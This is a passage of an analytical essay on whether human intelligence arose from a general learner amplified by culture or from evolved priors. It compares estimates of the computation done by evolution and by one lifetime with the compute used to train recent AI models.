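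Pope estimates that if a brain changes itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture keeps only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, the brain improved gradually, and human ability rose suddenly only because the results of learning began to accumulate. Developers do not discard what a network has learned after every small adjustment, so Pope sees no reason to expect a leap in AI from the same cause.

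The ratio is more an illustration than a measurement, because no one knows how one change in a brain compares with one generation of selection. Critics also dispute the historical account, since many young animals learn from their parents, so death does not erase everything learned in other species either. If passing on knowledge were enough to produce such enormous gains, we would expect other animals that do it to have built civilisations.

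*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, suggests that our ancestors could already pass on what they learned, and did so as far as it was worthwhile, until something else changed that made learning from others more valuable. Ideas might have begun to spread between people faster than people forgot them, after which ideas could evolve by themselves. Other possible causes are competition to outwit one another, life in larger groups, or selection for tamer and more cooperative people. Another reader objected that nobody has ruled out a small change in the brain's structure as the cause.

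These critics' arguments do not depend on specialised modules, and most of their explanations would work with a general learner. But they weaken the claim that a general learner plus culture is a complete explanation, because that combination does not explain why culture took off in only one species. Defenders can reply that other animals pass on only what their young can see them do, while a person can tell a story about a lion when none is present. The question then becomes why only humans acquired language, which Pope's figures do not address.

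### Counting the operations

Estimates of how much computing human-level AI should need depend heavily on whether they are based on evolution or on one person's lifetime of learning. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated both. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations (steps of arithmetic) a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and become skilled, a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra estimated about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution.

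Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation for evolution. They estimated that all the insects alive at any time have about 10²⁴ neurons between them, and raised the total to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second of activity, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, though the total depends greatly on how detailed the neuron model is. To run the simulation in one year, they say, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, but the figures they list for operations per neuron imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴.

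The computation developers use to train models is now some way past the scale of a lifetime. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, and a reply there adds that the largest Claude models may have used more. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

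| | Operations | Number of human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime (Cotra) | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 940 |
| All animal nervous systems during evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

The computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach Cotra's figure for evolution in about 22 years. Developers have already built broadly capable AI with at least 100 trillion times less computing than that figure, so they did not need to match evolution's computing first.

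This fits Byrnes's comparison of training to a lifetime much better than a comparison of training to evolution, but it does not prove that evolution contributed little to the human mind. Natural selection was a wasteful way of designing brains, since most of it acted on other things, such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. So even a modular mind might have needed only a tiny fraction of the 10⁴¹ operations.

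The lifetime figure is uncertain too, because estimates of how many operations a brain performs per second differ by several powers of ten. It also leaves out whatever evolution supplied in advance. The 10²⁴ operations cover most of the work of acquiring a child's knowledge if the cortex learns from scratch. But if the cortex starts with strong evolved priors, much of that work happened during evolution, and a machine without those priors would need more training to make up for them. The extra lifetimes in the table could reflect the missing priors, or only a learning rule less efficient than the brain's.

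### What machines trained on human culture can show

Shulman and Bostrom asked what we could learn from evolution about the prospects for AI. Now that general methods have produced broadly capable AI, we can reverse the argument and use AI to learn about evolution. AI's success is useful evidence because no selection effect guaranteed it. Humans would still be here to ask about intelligence if every attempt to build it had failed. So even under SSA, the success of AI makes it less likely that workable algorithms for intelligence are extremely rare.

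It also shows that networks that begin with random connections and a few broad biases can learn a wide range of skills, including writing prose, programming computers and solving mathematical problems. With enough of the right data, a learner can acquire these skills without innate concepts of nouns or numbers. This refutes the strongest version of the argument that general learners cannot work because there are too many possibilities to consider, but it does not refute the more modest claim that a child could not learn this way from far less data than the networks receive.

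Training a network on human writing limits what its success can show about natural selection. People with already evolved brains wrote the text, and it contains the results of thousands of years of discovery. When people write, they divide the world into objects, causes, promises and relatives. If evolution built some of those distinctions into us, a network could learn them from our sentences without having to evolve them. For example, a network that understands cheating may have learned about it from people with an innate sense of it, or from people who had learned about it themselves, and we couldn't tell which from the network's success.

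The first humans had no such library. They had to invent words and begin traditions before either was much use, a chicken-and-egg problem that Byrnes describes. Models that start with the library skip this stage, at which evolution may have needed luck. The engineers who chose the algorithms also had an advantage, because they knew from their own example that general intelligence was possible and worth looking for.

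A better test would exclude human culture. Researchers could put many general learners in a simulated world, with bodies, needs and limited lifetimes but no human text, and see how often they developed a language and began to build on one another's discoveries. If this happened in many different worlds, it would support the view that a general learner needs little more than sufficient size and other learners to interact with. If it happened only after the researchers added specific drives or a particular kind of environment, those additions would show what evolution may have had to supply.
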